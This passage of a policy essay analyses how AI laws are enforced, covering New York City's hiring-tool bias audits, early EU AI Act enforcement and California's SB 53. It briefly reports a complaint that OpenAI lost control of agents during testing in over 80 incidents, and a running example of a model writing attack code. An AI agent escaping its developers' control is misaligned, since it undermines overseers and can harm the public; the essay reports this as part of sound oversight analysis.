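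If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The women's ratio is just above 0.8.

Local Law 144 has no pass mark. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.4 can publish the number and keep using the tool, unless someone brings a case under ordinary discrimination law.

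Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that bases half of its decision on the software's score and half on an interview can therefore treat the software as exempt, while one that gives the same software's score 60% of the weight needs an audit. Candidates can't tell how an employer weighs the score.

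### What researchers found on employers' websites

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, recruited 155 students to search for audits and notices the way a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, the students checked 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell University graduates, and spent up to 30 minutes on each. Their searches and a follow-up email to employers turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Even among the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City, only 5 per cent had posted an audit.

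The study can't show whether the missing audits reflect mass disobedience, because an employer with no audit on its website may not use a hiring tool, may believe its tool is exempt, may still be looking for an auditor, or may be hiding a bad result. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not the ones that break the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

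Of the 26 employers that answered the email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. If their answers were honest and typical, the law would apply to only about 45 of the 391 employers, and 18 audits would mean 40 per cent compliance. But 26 is a small sample, and those employers had an interest in the answer.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined the quality of all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Slightly more than half had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had found only nine such ratios out of 386, but those 386 came from just 13 reports. With about 30 ratios in each report, low ones can be rare and still appear in many reports.

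A larger problem is that 83 per cent of the audits left out some candidates because their race or sex was unknown. Suppose 100 more women applied in the example above without stating their sex. If the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 75 out of 400, and their impact ratio would be 0.63 instead of 0.83. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.46. The audit would report 0.83 whether the true ratio was 0.63, 1.46 or anything in between.

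By a similar calculation, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 per cent of the ratios they tested could really be below 0.8. They think this worst case is unlikely. If the missing candidates resemble the known ones in race and sex, the figure is 28 per cent.

Some audits barely examined the tool. The law allows auditors to use test data when there are too few real candidates, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Random scores treat every group about equally, so such an audit would find little bias even in a very biased tool. Cen and Alur point out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

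### The Comptroller's audit of the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law and in December 2025 called it "ineffective". The city agency had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

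If all 17 were real, the agency caught about 6 per cent of them. The most it could fine an employer for one violation lasting a whole year is 365 × $1,500, or $547,500. So even if it had imposed the maximum fine for every violation it caught, an employer's expected fine would have been only about $32,000.

All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so posting a flawed audit put an employer at risk of a review. Employers that posted nothing faced little risk unless somebody complained.

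Complaining was difficult too. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. Rejected candidates also rarely know whether a person or a program turned them down. For both reasons, the small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

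The agency had a workbook for investigating these cases but did not use it, and it didn't consult the city's own technology office. It told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, and promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and review audits more carefully. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 possible violations. (Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI, sells bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.)

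### What the city has changed

The agency got a new commissioner in 2026, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It also has a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), the city council separately ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

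The new division has already helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. This shows how much an agency can do with staff who can analyse data. But the case was about pay, which is easier to check than bias, and it is too early to say whether Local Law 144 will get the same attention. When Gerchick and colleagues published their study in June 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law.

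### Which failures would affect any law

Employers' freedom to decide whether they are covered is mostly a flaw of this particular law. Legislators can define coverage using facts that are easier to check than how much weight an employer privately gives a score. California's SB 53 uses annual revenue and the amount of computing used in a training run. A regulator could also list frontier developers by name, because there are so few of them. But SB 53 gives developers a different kind of freedom by letting each one write the safety framework it has to follow.

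Relying on complaints was also a choice, made either by the lawmakers or by the agency. Wright and colleagues wrote that Local Law 144 gives the agency no power to start its own investigations, while the Comptroller found that the law does allow proactive enforcement. Complaints are a bad way to find breaches that victims can't see. A hospital attacked by someone using an AI model may know as little about the model as a rejected job candidate knows about the hiring software. A frontier AI regulator would therefore have to inspect developers without waiting for a complaint.

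The fines are also too small because publishing a bad audit can expose an employer to larger legal costs. Suppose an audit costs $50,000. The maximum yearly fine is about $550,000, so an employer that cared only about money would buy the audit if it thought it had more than a 9 per cent chance of paying that fine. But Wright and colleagues note that a published audit can also help someone sue the employer for discrimination. If a bad result would add $1 million to its expected legal costs, the employer would do better to publish nothing, even if it were certain to be fined.

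Raising the fines would help, and so would making employers send every audit to the agency, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend. An AI developer that expects bad test results to be used against it in court has a similar reason to hide them.

Of these problems, the lack of technical staff comes closest to being a fault of law in general. A legislature can create a duty without funding its enforcement, and a frontier model is much harder to check than a table of selection rates. Still, New York City already had technical experts in another office and didn't ask for their help, a management failure that a better statute might not have prevented.

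### Four months of European enforcement

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. By early December it had not announced any fines under these powers.

On 24 August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The office now expects developers to have their documents ready, and it asked additional questions of those whose models pose systemic risk.

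The requests went to more than 30 developers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web. Some were about the safety of the most advanced models. Others were about copyright and transparency, particularly at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published the required summary of their training data. A misleading answer can itself lead to a fine.

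The Hugging Face break-in put more pressure on the Commission. According to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. In September a Commission spokesman said that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission has not announced a recall.

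Four months without a fine is weak evidence that there will never be one. Under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, the Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. But a developer matching Anthropic's 2026 pace could release 13 new top models in two years. A fine could still deter the next breach, but by then a dangerous model would have been on sale for a long time unless the Commission had restricted it.

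Enforcement looks less certain for other parts of the AI Act. National authorities will do much of the enforcement for high-risk uses, which include the kind of hiring software that New York City regulates. Yicai reports that by March 2026 only 8 of the 27 member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for this work, although the deadline was August 2025. The high-risk rules have been postponed until December 2027, which gives the others more time. If they don't use it to hire people who understand the software, Europe could repeat New York's mistakes on a much larger scale.

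### California's first year

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the state has not announced a penalty under it. The law enforces a company's own safety promises, so a company benefits from unclear wording, which can make a breach hard to prove. In February, for example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's safety framework required for models with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work on its own for long periods.

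When the state did sue OpenAI in November, over the Hugging Face break-in, it relied on its older laws on business practices and public nuisance. It wants $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If a court counted each of the other 53 as one violation by both entities, the penalty would be

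53 × 2 × $2,500 = $265,000

which is trivial for OpenAI. The total would be much larger if the court counted every customer who read a misleading statement.

SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the older laws cover harm far below its threshold for a catastrophe and let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests models. Such an order would probably matter more to the company than the money.

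The toughest action against a frontier developer so far came in June, when the US government used export controls, rather than either of these AI laws, to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Governments are clearly willing to use binding powers against these companies, but we can infer little from that order about whether they will enforce the detailed safety duties in AI laws.

### What laws change without fines

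Defenders of SB 53 think the number of fines is the wrong measure of its success. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way to produce evidence. Companies know the technology best, so they design their own safety practices and disclose how well these work, and the government checks what they say. Legislators can then use this evidence to write better rules. Several of the report's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives incident reports, so they know the subject well but not all of them are disinterested.

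Published frameworks provide some support for this view. Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. A large developer can still weaken a promise, but if it materially changes its framework, it must now publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The Seoul commitments achieved less, since several companies that signed them never published a framework. But SB 53 also carries a fine, so nobody can say how well the duty to publish would work without it.

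Local Law 144 changed some employers' behaviour even while the city was barely enforcing it. Some stopped using automated hiring tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had kept its tools but no longer used them for jobs in the city. It is unclear whether this helped candidates, because the law doesn't require audits of human recruiters, who may be more biased than the software they replaced.

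Incident reports are harder to assess because companies send them confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027, so there isn't one yet. The complaint against OpenAI suggests the public may be unaware of many incidents. If its figures are right, OpenAI had publicly disclosed at most a third of the incidents it later admitted to investigators. Legal powers had a real benefit here, because the state learned about the rest before any court had imposed a penalty. But the state also complains that OpenAI's replies to its subpoenas contained little new information.

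Singer and colleagues accept that SB 53 is only a first step and that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller reports of serious incidents. Even OpenAI asked the state in August to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September, after the summer's incidents, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revive parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, the state announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

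This is roughly how a law meant to produce evidence should lead to stricter rules. But much of the evidence came from companies' own announcements about their agents, so it is unclear how much SB 53 contributed.

Whistleblowers can tell a regulator what a company leaves out of its reports. California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger, and the EU's AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers. However, late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group it protects, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The final version covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

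In the running example, the tester who saw the model write attack code in 3 attempts out of 100 would probably belong to that group, but a salesperson who heard managers agree to hide the result probably would not. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. That may not help the salesperson, because releasing the model might be legal.
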